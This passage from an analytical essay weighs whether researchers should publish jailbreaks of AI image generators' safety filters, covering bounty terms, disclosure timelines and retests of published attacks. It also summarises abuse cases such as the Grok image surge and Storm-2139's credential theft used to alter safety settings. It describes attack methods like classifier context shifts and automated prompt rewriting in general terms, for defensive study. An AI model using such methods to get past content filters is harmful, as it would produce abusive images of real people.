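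Some researchers can't choose whether to publish an attack method because they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Company bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can have strict terms for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a method that reliably gets dangerous biological information past its filters. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part. They may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic may publish the data they submit and use it indefinitely.

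In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made its own biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement, which in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Both companies' programmes concern text about biology, where one detailed answer could contribute to many deaths, so they are little guide to what terms would be reasonable for a filter that misses gore. OpenAI's (2026) public safety bounty, launched in March, generally excludes jailbreaks, although the company may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

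Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, restricts researchers from publishing what they report, even if the company judges the report invalid or out of scope. It recommends coordinated disclosure for new public programmes, but researchers still need the company's explicit permission to publish. If a programme states no policy, the default is that they may never publish.

News organisations have also held methods back. The BBC described Mindgard's pictures and OpenAI's response but did not disclose the prompt. Axios reviewed the prompt and described it only in general terms. Malwarebytes did not link to Mindgard's post, partly because the pictures might distress readers and partly because OpenAI had apparently not answered Mindgard's report when the post went up. But the Malwarebytes article summarised the technique, which undercut the second reason.

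### Objections and replies

A common objection is that someone else will find the method anyway. Mindgard's jailbreak was a small change to a prompt that many people were already sharing as a joke, so others could easily have found it by accident. Withholding a method that is so easy to find delays its spread only briefly. Suppose a company needs 60 days to repair a gap, publicity wouldn't speed up the repair, and somebody else finds and spreads the method at a random time, after m days on average. Withholding then keeps the method out of circulation for an average of m(1 − e^(−60/m)) days before the repair. That is 5 days if m is 5, 31 days if m is 40, and 52 days if m is 200.

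The calculation treats rediscovery as equivalent to publication, which makes withholding look worse than it is. Someone who finds a prompt independently may keep it or share it with a few friends, whereas a paper or news story makes it available to everyone. Still, withholding a method accomplishes little if another researcher is about to publish it. The BBC withheld the technique on 18 June, and Mindgard posted its own description four days later.

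Critics also object that secrecy protects companies from embarrassment and lets them leave flaws unrepaired. In *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, binreaper complains that a company using Bugcrowd can refuse permission to publish, that it has no documented deadline for answering, and that researchers can't appeal. The blogger is an interested party, but Bugcrowd's rules do require the company's permission to publish.

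A supporter of withholding can reply that researchers need to keep only the method secret. They can still announce that the filter fails, how often and for what kind of picture, and the BBC's story suggests that this can be enough to get a company's attention. The reply is good, but people who have signed an agreement covering all their findings can't announce even that much. Confidentiality terms that broad go well beyond what the four premises justify. A ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is also hard to defend once the method no longer works on any major product.

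The most serious objection to withholding methods is that other researchers can't check a result without them. Reported success rates need checking. When Kharlapenko and colleagues applied stricter, human-checked standards to earlier attacks with reported rates as high as about 30%, the rates fell to near zero. They didn't have the code or the original starting prompts for one recent method, JANUS, so they had to write their own version. It failed against DALL·E 3, but a reader can't tell whether JANUS doesn't work on that product or their version was faulty.

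Controlled access is a partial answer. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use pictures to get harmful text from a model, has a public archive of an automated judge's scores for each response and a restricted archive of selected test pictures and the model's exact words. Human reviewers agreed with the judge 80% of the time, which gives readers without access some idea of how far to trust the scores.

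Access on request depends on the researcher granting it, who may stop answering emails or decide that a critic doesn't count as "verified". An independent archive would be better placed to decide who gets access, because it would have no stake in the result. Even one outside check can be informative. When Axios tried Mindgard's prompt on Grok, the chatbot repeatedly refused to produce an image, and Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Readers know about that discrepancy only because Mindgard gave the prompt to an outlet that was free to report the failure.

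## Reporting first and publishing part of the finding

Most researchers who jailbreak image generators now combine coordinated disclosure with partial publication. Kharlapenko and colleagues say their partial release follows "common practice" in the field. Villa and colleagues redacted their harmful prompts and cited two earlier image-safety papers as precedents.

A company that receives the prompt first can block it before the public sees it, and its staff can question the researcher while the product still behaves as it did in the test. Publishing afterwards keeps some of the pressure and outside checking that full disclosure provides. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) argues that safety researchers gain more from a quick, well-documented report of a weakness than from a fuller study six months later. Mukhopadhyay also thinks a public set of test prompts is worth the risk of misuse, because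 developers can use it to measure and retrain their own systems.

### From the first picture to publication

The researcher first confirms the failure with as few pictures as possible. One verified picture is enough, and a handful of further tries gives a rough failure rate. Villa and colleagues automated what they could and let nobody outside the team handle the prompts or pictures. Harmless stand-ins can help explain an attack. In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) presented software that automatically searches for prompts that get past image filters. To illustrate it, they added their own filter, which blocked cats and dogs, and printed pictures of the cats and dogs that got through.

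The researcher next needs to find every affected company. In Mukhopadhyay's tests, prompts developed against one of three generators worked on the others 53% to 56% of the time. But testing more products means producing more prohibited pictures and notifying more companies. Mukhopadhyay did not run a larger study partly because it would have meant earlier disclosure to more organisations. Once a researcher has tested a few products, it makes sense to warn the remaining companies without testing theirs. Makers of apps that run on someone else's generator need a warning too, and the company that hosts the generator is in the best position to send it.

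A useful report gives the company:

- the product, version and settings, and the time of each attempt, so that staff can look for the pictures in the company's own logs
- the exact prompts, sent through an encrypted channel
- the number of attempts, the number of prohibited pictures and who judged them
- the filter that seems to have failed, and whether reworded prompts also work
- the names of the other companies receiving the report
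- what the researcher plans to publish, and on what date

The embargo between reporting a flaw and publishing it has ranged from less than a week to almost ten months. The New York Times (2023) reported that the researchers who found a jailbreak for the major chatbots had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about it earlier that week. 0DIN (2025), a programme Mozilla founded to reward people who find flaws in generative AI, lists a low-severity DALL·E 3 jailbreak as disclosed on 13 March 2025 and published on 12 August, 152 days later. Villa and colleagues reported a flaw in DALL·E 3's interface on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later. Their paper appeared at a conference the following August, 298 days after the report.

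The chatbot researchers gave only a few days' notice because, they said, nobody knew how to prevent all attacks of that kind. The companies could block the particular prompts quickly, and waiting another three months would probably not have produced a general repair. An image company that has to collect data and retrain a classifier can make better use of those three months. Researchers can allow for this difference by setting two dates, an early one for announcing that the filter fails and a later one for describing how. Any embargo ends when the first public copy of the paper appears, which may be a preprint posted months before the conference.

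The researcher tests again before publishing. *SurrogatePrompt* (2023), a study of Midjourney and Stability AI's DreamStudio, notified both companies and found the risks from its prompts "significantly mitigated" in later versions. That finding covers only the prompts in the paper, so the underlying weakness may remain. A good retest uses the old prompts and some new ones that rely on the same weakness. The researcher can make far more attempts at this stage than at the start, because a filter that now works produces no prohibited pictures, and one that doesn't will usually fail early.

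The researcher then chooses how much detail to publish, which can differ between findings in the same paper. *SurrogatePrompt* covers violent and adult pictures, but later testing suggested that the attack might also produce CSAM. The team published only statistics on that risk, without the prompts or pictures.

The last step is to publish with a dated disclosure statement. The statement should name the companies, give the dates of the reports and replies, describe the retest, and explain what the researcher has withheld and how to ask for it.

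### Three companies, one of which never answers

Suppose that on 2 March two researchers find that an image generator run by a company called Alder draws graphic injuries if the request takes a certain form. They try the prompt ten times and get three pictures that both consider violations of Alder's rules. They then try it up to ten times on each of four other products, stopping at a product's first prohibited picture. A product from Birch fails on the fourth try and one from Cedar on the seventh. The other two products block all ten attempts, but this doesn't show that their filters are reliable, since a filter that fails a quarter of the time would block ten in a row about 6% of the time. The researchers send the makers of those two products a short warning. In all, the researchers have made five prohibited pictures.

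On 9 March the researchers send full reports to Alder, Birch and Cedar and say they will publish on 23 April, 45 days later. Alder replies within two days and asks for another 30 days to retrain its classifier. Birch sends an automated acknowledgement. Cedar doesn't answer, so the researchers write again on 16 March and 30 March, using a different address each time. They also ask Alder whether it knows anyone at Cedar.

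They retest on 20 April. Alder's product had failed in three of ten tries, but with so small a sample the true rate could have been as low as 7%. To be fairly confident that a 7% failure rate is gone, they need a little over 40 blocked attempts in a row. They make 45, and Alder's product blocks them all. It then lets through the fourth of their reworded prompts, so Alder has blocked the original prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. Birch's product blocks both the original and the reworded prompts, although Birch has never replied to them. Cedar's product still fails, on the third try.

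The researchers could wait for Cedar, but then any company could stop publication by ignoring its mail. They could print the prompt, but it still works on Cedar's product. On 23 April they publish the existence of the failure, the category, the rates and all three names, but not the kind of request that causes it. Alder gets its extra 30 days for the method only. The disclosure statement is short:

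> We reported this failure to Alder, Birch and Cedar on 9 March. Alder replied on 11 March and is retraining its classifier. Birch sent an automated reply. Cedar had not answered any of our three messages by 23 April. When we retested on 20 April, Alder blocked the original prompt but not a reworded one, Birch blocked both, and the original still worked on Cedar's product.

If the researchers name Cedar, abusers learn where to look, but app makers also learn that they need a second filter. For gore, that benefit seems to outweigh the risk. If the failure produced nude fakes of real people, naming the one product that still made them would be much harder to defend. The researchers might then withhold the name for a while and take the evidence to a regulator or the app stores that carry the product.

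By 23 May, 75 days after the first report, Alder blocks the reworded prompts as well, but Cedar has still not replied and its product still fails. The researchers decide that people who build other filters have waited long enough to learn what to test for, so they publish the general kind of request that got past the filters, though a more cautious pair might hold even that back. The researchers share the prompts and code only with developers whose identity they have checked, and plan to test Cedar's product again in six months.

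### What five papers disclosed

Real disclosures are usually less complete than the invented one. According to ZME Science, OpenAI updated its models in response to Yang and colleagues' attack while Stability AI was still working on its defences. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found failures that carried over to products from OpenAI and Google. The table compares these two papers with three others.

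| Paper | Companies told | How long before | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI and Stability AI both responded | Unclear | Search code, some NSFW pictures | Full prompt set, which later researchers requested |
| Villa and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI | 298 days for the interface flaw; no date for the paper itself | Code, and data with harmful prompts redacted | Harmful prompts, in an encrypted file |
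| Mukhopadhyay, May 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Stability AI | "Prior to submission", no dates | Code, all 100 jailbreak prompts, some pictures | Most pictures |
| Xie and colleagues, July 2026 | None named in the abstract | No date in the abstract | Rates and general method | No release terms in the abstract |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues, September 2026 | "Affected vendors", unnamed | "Before publication", no dates | Planned: search software, test system, three sets of judging criteria | Prompts, attack strategies, pictures, two sets of criteria |

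Villa and colleagues give the most useful statement because it includes dates that OpenAI could dispute if they were wrong. But those dates are for a flaw that leaked information about how DALL·E 3 worked, not for the jailbreaks in the paper. OpenAI received the whole paper before publication, but the researchers don't say when. They also don't mention any fix or explain who is allowed to have the encrypted prompts.

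Mukhopadhyay names the companies and admits that no repair had been confirmed at the time of writing. The ethics statement says the paper presents the jailbreak prompts only "at a high level of abstraction", but an appendix prints several of them word for word and the public release includes them all.

Kharlapenko and colleagues don't name the companies, give dates or report any replies. Their phrase "before publication" could mean before the preprint, which is already public, or before the software release, which is still to come. Readers therefore can't tell whether the companies heard about the attack before everyone else did.

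### Xie and colleagues' 36,000 pictures

Xie and colleagues studied why an image classifier can catch a prohibited picture in one setting and miss a similar one in another. Changing only the harmless parts of a scene can mislead a classifier, an effect they call a context shift. They measured it by generating 36,000 NSFW pictures with AI and running them through several classifiers, including the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini. Depending on the classifier, 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual pictures passed as safe.

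In the second stage, they trained a language model on these failures to rewrite prompts it hadn't seen. Rewriting made a prompt up to six times as likely to yield a picture that escaped detection. A sixfold increase requires a starting rate below 17%, so it can't have occurred with the weakest classifiers. The failures also carried over to commercial image and video generators. With DALL·E 3, the chance of getting an NSFW picture rose from zero to more than 50%.

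These figures don't measure how often the filters fail in everyday use. The pictures deliberately tested one suspected weakness, and the DALL·E 3 result depends on the choice of prompts and on who judged the output. Kharlapenko and colleagues reached 13% on the same product with a different attack, counting only violations that people had confirmed. The differences between classifiers are more informative, because one could miss nine times as much of the same kind of material as another, though a developer choosing between them would also need each one's false-alarm rate.

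Whether such a collection should be public depends on who would gain more from it. People who build classifiers need synthetic examples, because Qu and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on AI-generated pictures. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) describes a defence built on a collection that includes 400,000 synthetic pictures with their prompts, plus 20,000 examples altered to be harder to classify. But that team generated its NSFW material with a language model and an image model that anyone can download, and a builder who is short of prohibited pictures can do the same. Finding out which pictures get past which classifier takes more work, and that record is probably the most valuable part of Xie and colleagues' collection.

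It is valuable to evaders for the same reason. In the second stage of the study, the researchers used a set of failures to build a tool that writes better attacks. Someone else with the same failures and some experience of training models could probably do the same.

However, a builder needs thousands of examples to retrain a classifier, while an evader may need only three prompts that work. Printing a small sample in a paper therefore gives evaders most of what they want and builders almost nothing. Sharing the whole collection with a limited number of builders lets them retrain their classifiers and gives evaders almost nothing, provided that it doesn't leak.

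Different parts of the collection also carry different risks. The pictures are less useful to an evader than the prompts, although a language model can describe a picture well enough to recover something close to its prompt, and holding sexual pictures creates other problems. The rewriting model has the weakest case for release. Defenders could use it to produce fresh tests, but an evader could use it without understanding anything about classifiers. Releasing everything without restriction would probably help evaders more than builders. Sharing the pictures and failure records only with builders they have vetted would probably reverse that, and the researchers could run the rewriting model for those builders without handing it over.

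### How much protection partial release gives

Critics of the middle position can point out that the ethics statements in such papers are often formulaic. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) restricts access to NSFW-200, a set of about 200 explicit prompts, and requires researchers to request it through "an IRB-approved process". An IRB, or institutional review board, approves research on human subjects at a university or hospital. But Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute NSFW-200 to the *SneakyPrompt* team and used it in their own tests. Because other people already have the list, a later team can't do much to protect it by restricting access.

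The criticism is fair, but more specific statements would answer it. Conferences could require a short form listing each company's name, the date it received the report, its reply and the result of any retest. Inventing these details would be risky because the named companies could contradict them, whereas nobody can contradict a claim to have told "affected vendors".

A more awkward objection is that released code can regenerate the prompts a team has withheld. Supporters of partial release can reply that code becomes less effective as filters change. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the official *SneakyPrompt* code, it still got past an open model every time, as its makers had reported, but never got past DALL·E 3. This result is reassuring about three-year-old code, but much less so about code released the week a paper comes out. That is an argument for delaying the code until after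 the retest.

Companies can also watch for attempts to find a way past the filter. Villa and colleagues suggest looking for runs of very similar requests that alternate between blocked and accepted, a pattern few ordinary users would produce. They warn that a well-funded attacker can spread the requests over many accounts, and that this kind of monitoring intrudes on users' privacy.

Withholding the code doesn't guarantee much protection either. Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt or adapted two other attacks from their published descriptions, and on open models came within four percentage points of the reported success rates. That helps replication, but it also means a sufficiently detailed description can give attackers much of what the code would. Before publishing, a team could test for this by giving the proposed release to a colleague who hasn't seen the prompts, along with a fixed budget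 and a week. If the colleague produces working prompts, the team is withholding very little.

The third objection is that researchers who offer access on request rarely explain how they will vet the people who ask. Mukhopadhyay offers the full dataset to "vetted safety researchers" under a data use agreement, and Villa and colleagues offer their prompts to "future researchers", but neither says who qualifies. Requiring an IRB is at least a definite test, though an odd one for this purpose, because IRBs mainly protect study participants and may not consider what happens if a list of prompts leaks. A small company that builds classifiers may not have an IRB.

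The researcher can make vetting more predictable by publishing the criteria, naming the person who decides, promising an answer within a few weeks and arranging for someone else to take over if that person changes jobs. A data use agreement has more force when an employer signs it, because a university or company has something to lose. Adding a few dummy prompts unique to each copy would help trace a leak but wouldn't undo it.

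Requests matter less if outsiders can do useful work with the public part. Villa and colleagues made their 3,402 test prompts by combining 42 base prompts with 27 languages and three opening phrases. For each redacted prompt, they published a hash, a short code computed from the text. Someone who already has a prompt can use the hash to check whether it matches, and anyone can use the hashes to tell which results belong to the same prompt. The conference gave their code and data a Distinguished Artifact Award, so the redacted materials were evidently still useful, although the judges may have had access to more than the public does.

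Hashes and encryption have limits too. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can test guesses against it, much as Rando and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion's hidden list. Some of the base prompts came from published papers, which makes them easier to guess. If one approved recipient leaks the key to the encrypted file, it will open every copy people have already downloaded, and the researchers can't change the key on those copies.

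## Evidence on whether publication helps abusers or defenders

Supporters and opponents of publishing attack methods disagree partly about facts. Publishing a method does little damage if it soon stops working or if abusers don't get their methods from research. If published attacks keep working, withholding them protects people, unless abusers have an easier way to get the same images.

### Retesting old attacks

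Much of the best evidence on old attacks comes from RISE, a September 2026 study of commercial image filters by Kharlapenko and colleagues. The RISE software has a language model write general strategies for producing prompts, tests the resulting prompts on an image generator and refines the strategies that score best. The researchers also reran several earlier attacks and compared methods mainly on female nudity, which every tested product prohibits.

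They first checked the automated judges that earlier studies had used to count successes. Team members labelled about 1,300 generated images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only the explicit ones as successes. The labellers' agreement on nudity was 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even the human labels are somewhat uncertain.

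The table compares four judges on 189 nudity-test images from DALL·E 3, 53 of which people had labelled explicit. The counts are approximate and were calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Explicit images caught (of 53) | Other images wrongly flagged (of 136) |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 4 | 2 |
| Q16 | 30 | 81 |
| InternVL2 | 42 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the team's written criteria | 37 | 18 |

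NudeNet, a free nudity detector, missed nearly all the violations. InternVL2, a general model that reads images and text, caught most of them, but nearly two-thirds of the images it flagged were not violations. Gemini did better, though the sample was slightly biased in its favour because the researchers deliberately included many images that Gemini had scored highly. They used Gemini to guide the search and had people confirm the nudity results.

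For RISE's final-stage rates, a prompt counts as successful if at least one of its three images is a violation.

| Product | Success by Gemini's scores | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.1% | 3.3% |

If the three tries are independent, the GPT-Image-2 figure means about 1.1% of individual images were violations. Other prohibited content often got through more easily than nudity on the two newer products, but this pattern was less consistent on DALL·E 3. For graphic violence, the researchers estimate success rates of 19% on GPT-Image-2, 21% on Nano Banana 2 and 5% on DALL·E 3. To get these figures, they scaled down Gemini's counts according to its error rate on a labelled sample. People agreed less about what counts as graphic violence than about what counts as nudity.

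The older attacks did much worse. PGJ and MACPrompt, both newer than *SneakyPrompt*, got past open models more than 90% of the time in the team's reruns, but like *SneakyPrompt* they produced no human-confirmed violations on DALL·E 3. The team also tried 2,048 prompts released by another project, DREAM. Gemini classified about 16 of them (0.8%) as successful on DALL·E 3 and none as successful on GPT-Image-2.

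### Why the old attacks failed

Some of these attacks may never have worked as well as reported, which makes it harder to conclude that companies fixed the weaknesses after researchers published them. One method, FGPI, had a reported success rate of 86% on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues built an imitation of it and ran 75 prompts on an open model, which produced 55 successes under a weak judge and 5 under Gemini.

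RPG-RT, which had reported a 31% success rate on DALL·E 3, fell even further. In the rerun, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts (52%) as successes, while Gemini accepted 3 images from 990 requests (0.3%). The first percentage is of prompts and the second is of requests, but Gemini accepted images from at most 3 of the 33 prompts (9%).

Bad judges can't explain the three attacks that scored zero, because their own judges also gave them zero on DALL·E 3. Two of the zeros may be due to how the team reproduced the attacks. PGJ originally used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts, but GPT-4 now refuses, so the team substituted its own model. It rebuilt MACPrompt from the published description, again with a substitute model. Both versions worked on open models, so a gross error is unlikely, but they may have lost something that mattered on a harder target. The zero for *SneakyPrompt* is the least likely to come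 from a reproduction error, because the team had its official code.

The DREAM result is even weaker evidence about repairs. The project's prompts came from tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with filters added, so a prompt's failure on GPT-Image-2 doesn't show that a flaw was fixed, because the prompt may never have worked there.

A company can also stop an attack it doesn't know about. The RISE team attached OpenAI's moderation model to an open generator and trained two kinds of attack against a lenient threshold, where 8% and 13% of their images succeeded. When the team switched to a strict threshold without changing the generator, both rates fell to zero, even though nobody had studied the attacks or blocked particular prompts. OpenAI may have tightened DALL·E 3 in response to papers, news stories or its own tests, and a success rate of zero would not show which.

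A better experiment would start with a set of prompts that bypass one product's filter on the same day. The researcher would report a random half to the company, withhold the rest, and retest both halves a month later. If the reported prompts failed more often, the report had an effect. A similar trial of publication would be harder to justify because it would require publishing working prompts.

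Some evidence also suggests that an attack can keep working after it is publicized. Three weeks after Mindgard publicly described its ChatGPT jailbreak, Axios reported that the firm had found the same method made Grok draw nude women or bloody body parts with "little to no instructions", but Axios's own attempts failed.

Filter strength varies widely between products. In the first stage of the search, RISE's human-confirmed success rate for nudity was 40% on Leonardo.ai, another commercial generator, and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2. Old methods are probably much less useful on the strictest products, but an abuser can look for one with a weaker filter.

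### Where abusers found their methods

Published research has no known role in four prominent abuse cases. If abusers learned mainly from research, some well-documented cases should trace back to papers.

The first case is the sexual fakes of Taylor Swift that spread on X in January 2024. Press reports at the time pointed to a Telegram group whose members exchanged prompts for Microsoft's image generator. If those reports are right, this was a jailbreak case in which users learned the methods from each other.

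In the second case, which involved a criminal business, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 over the abuse of its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named the main developers of tools built to get around the guardrails. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that the four people named were from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, that Microsoft had a code repository taken down, and that a court let the company seize a web domain.

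Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that members of Storm-2139 collected customers' login credentials from public sources, used them to enter AI services, altered the services' safety settings and resold the access. They also supplied detailed instructions for making non-consensual intimate images, often of celebrities. The group created its own tools and instructions, though its developers could have read attack papers without anyone noticing. The use of stolen credentials also makes account suspension a weaker defence, because the suspended account belongs to someone else.

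The third case is a Reddit forum about jailbreaking chatbots. It had more than 200,000 followers before Reddit banned it, according to WIRED's December 2025 story *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. Users there used Google and OpenAI products to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. Mwende (2025) reports in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* that users exchanged prompts and techniques in a thread titled "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy". A forum of that size can spread a prompt much further than most academic papers can.

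The fourth case, the flood of Grok images in January 2026, was by far the largest. Most of the images apparently needed no jailbreak. A new feature let X users alter other people's photos by asking Grok in a public post, and many asked it to undress women and children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted from Grok's account.

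*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images on X in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The surge began after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The reporters used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

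The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about 3 million sexualised images overall. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to around 23,000, with a sampling error of roughly 4,500 either way.

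The center's definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the center did not analyse the prompts or the original photos, or determine whether anyone had consented. Its figure of 3 million is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate images, and it can't be used to work out how many users bypassed a filter. Some people did jailbreak Grok, and Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* points to a 404 Media investigation of one such group.

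But the main surge followed a product launch and a celebrity's posts, and it subsided when X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. Users could get bikini images just by asking for them, so withholding every jailbreak paper would probably have made little difference to the total.

Researchers can also get methods from the public, as Mindgard did with the viral prompt it altered. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) write that online communities frequently share prompt patterns that produce restricted images. They tested rewording that anyone could do by hand and reported success rates of up to 74%.

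The 74% needs the same caution as the older rates. Mustafa and colleagues compared their approach with other attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old open model, using automated judges that included Q16, which did badly in the RISE check. They counted a prompt as successful if any of four images got through. Their best handwritten approach averaged 72%, against 87% for the best automated method. Both figures may be inflated, but the modest gap suggests that an abuser gains little from research software on a weakly protected model. Good software or a verified prompt could help an abuser much more on GPT-Image-2, where RISE needed thousands of requests to reach 3%.

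These cases are limited evidence that research is harmless. Reporters find abuse that happens in large public forums or ends up in court. A person who downloads a research team's code and uses it privately would not appear in these accounts, and a forum user may pass on a trick without knowing that it came from a paper. The cases suggest that people can commit abuse on a large scale without using research, but they don't show whether a paper that printed working prompts would add to the abuse.

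### What defenders gained from published attacks

Defenders have used published attack material. The RISE team could test *SneakyPrompt* and RPG-RT properly because their code was public. FGPI had released nothing usable, so the team tested an imitation that may differ from the real method, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the 86% figure was right. Without access to other people's attacks, developers might still be measuring filters with NudeNet and trusting the results.

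*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a more direct example, collects 6,432 prompts that lead to risky images and labels each with a category and the reason it is risky. The researchers used the collection to compare attacks with defences inside and outside the image model. They also built a detector that looks for the stated reason for the risk, and report that it significantly outperformed existing detectors. Xie and colleagues' record of which pictures fool which classifier could be similarly useful.

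However, defenders didn't always need unrestricted publication to get these benefits. The DREAM prompts are available only for academic safety research, and the RISE team could still test them. The prompt list the team used for *SneakyPrompt* is also restricted. These examples support sharing attack data with people who build or test filters, but they give little reason to put working prompts in a paper that anyone can read.

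The studies also do not show how much protection reached the public. A detector can perform better in a paper without any company adopting it, and companies rarely say which research led them to change a filter. The benefit to people who might appear in fakes is mostly inferred from the well-documented benefit to researchers.

### What withholding costs an attacker

Withholding details of an attack helps only if they are hard to replace. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that experienced research engineers needed substantial further research and development to rebuild a partly published attack from the public paper. This is useful evidence because the institute watched people try, whereas most researchers only assert that their omissions will slow attackers.

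The attack targeted text models with some of the strongest safeguards in use, and the paper doesn't report how many engineers took part or how long they worked. The RISE team rebuilt MACPrompt, which suggests that image attacks may be easier to reconstruct, but the team's version of JANUS failed on DALL·E 3.

Withholding code seems to create anywhere from a little to a great deal of extra work for a skilled attacker, depending on the method. It hinders an unskilled attacker more, because someone who can't program may be unable to rebuild even a simple tool.

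Publishing a filter failure does less harm if abusers can get the picture elsewhere. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, but for images it matters just as much whether they need it. Nudification sites, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, require no jailbreak. Fortune (2023) reported that developers were building such apps on free open models. Researchers writing for USENIX, a computing association, examined twenty of these sites and say that users need neither technical skill nor powerful hardware.

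Indicator, a publication that tracks online deception, found that ten of the leading nudification sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had nearly 2 million visits to its main domain. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools since 10 September. Visit counts don't measure how many people used the sites or how many images they made, and some visitors will have been curious or put off by the price. Still, anyone who saw an advertisement for a nudification app on Instagram could use the app more easily than they could apply a research paper.

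Some people run open models on their own computers. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users teaching each other to make sexual fakes at home as the legal consequences of sharing them grow more serious. They send no prompts to a company that might keep a record or close their account. An abuser worried about being caught may therefore prefer an open model to a jailbroken ChatGPT, even if the pictures are worse.

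Open models vary in how well they resist unsafe requests. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of jailbreak. Many retained some resistance even without a separate filter. Others were high-risk, including models made for NSFW pictures and some that had seemed harmless before testing. The researchers also found that judging a jailbreak's success with a detector alone greatly overstates the practical risk, because many flagged pictures are distorted or don't match the request.

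An open model picked at random may be disappointing, but an abuser needs only one that works, and forums can recommend it. Open models are probably a good substitute for someone willing to spend an evening installing software. People who aren't willing can use nudification sites, but these mainly produce nude images. Someone who can't install software and wants a violent or hateful picture of a real person has fewer alternatives, so withholding a prompt that gets past a phone app's filter is more likely to stop that person.

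### A rough estimate of the harm

A simple calculation can show which of these uncertainties matter most. Suppose that a paper publishes a method for GPT-Image-2 and 1,000 would-be abusers read about it. Only 20% of them have no other route to the pictures, and each of those people tries five prompts a day. If 3.27% of prompts succeed, the rate that people confirmed for RISE's nudity attacks on that product, then over 30 days:

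1,000 × 0.20 × 5 × 0.0327 × 30 ≈ 980 successful prompts

If the company closes the gap after 3 days, the total is 98. Each success yields at least one prohibited image, so the totals are also minimum numbers of images. Every input except the success rate is invented. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input, with starting value | Lower value | 30-day total | Higher value | 30-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
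| Would-be abusers (1,000) | 100 | 98 | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Share with no other route (20%) | 5% | 250 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Prompts a day (5) | 1 | 200 | 20 | 3,900 |
| Success rate (3.27%) | 0.8% | 240 | 13.3% | 4,000 |

Keeping the gap open for 90 days would raise the starting total to 2,900. The lower success rate is for the DREAM prompts on DALL·E 3, as scored by Gemini, and the higher one is RISE's on the same product. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the total. The number of readers who would attempt abuse is probably the least certain input, and none of the studies measures it.

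The success rate depends heavily on what the paper prints. RISE's 3.27% is an average over many software-generated prompts, most of which failed. If the paper printed one verified prompt that worked half the time, the same 200 people would produce 15,000 successes in 30 days. A paper that reported only the failure rate would give them no method and would add close to zero successes to the total.

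The calculation also assumes that these people would have failed without the paper. If they could have reached a 1% success rate by rewording prompts themselves, publication adds only 2.27 percentage points, and the 30-day total falls from 980 to about 680. However, the calculation ignores the 800 people who had another route, which could make the estimate too low. Some of them might make more pictures, or more convincing ones, if they could use a better product.

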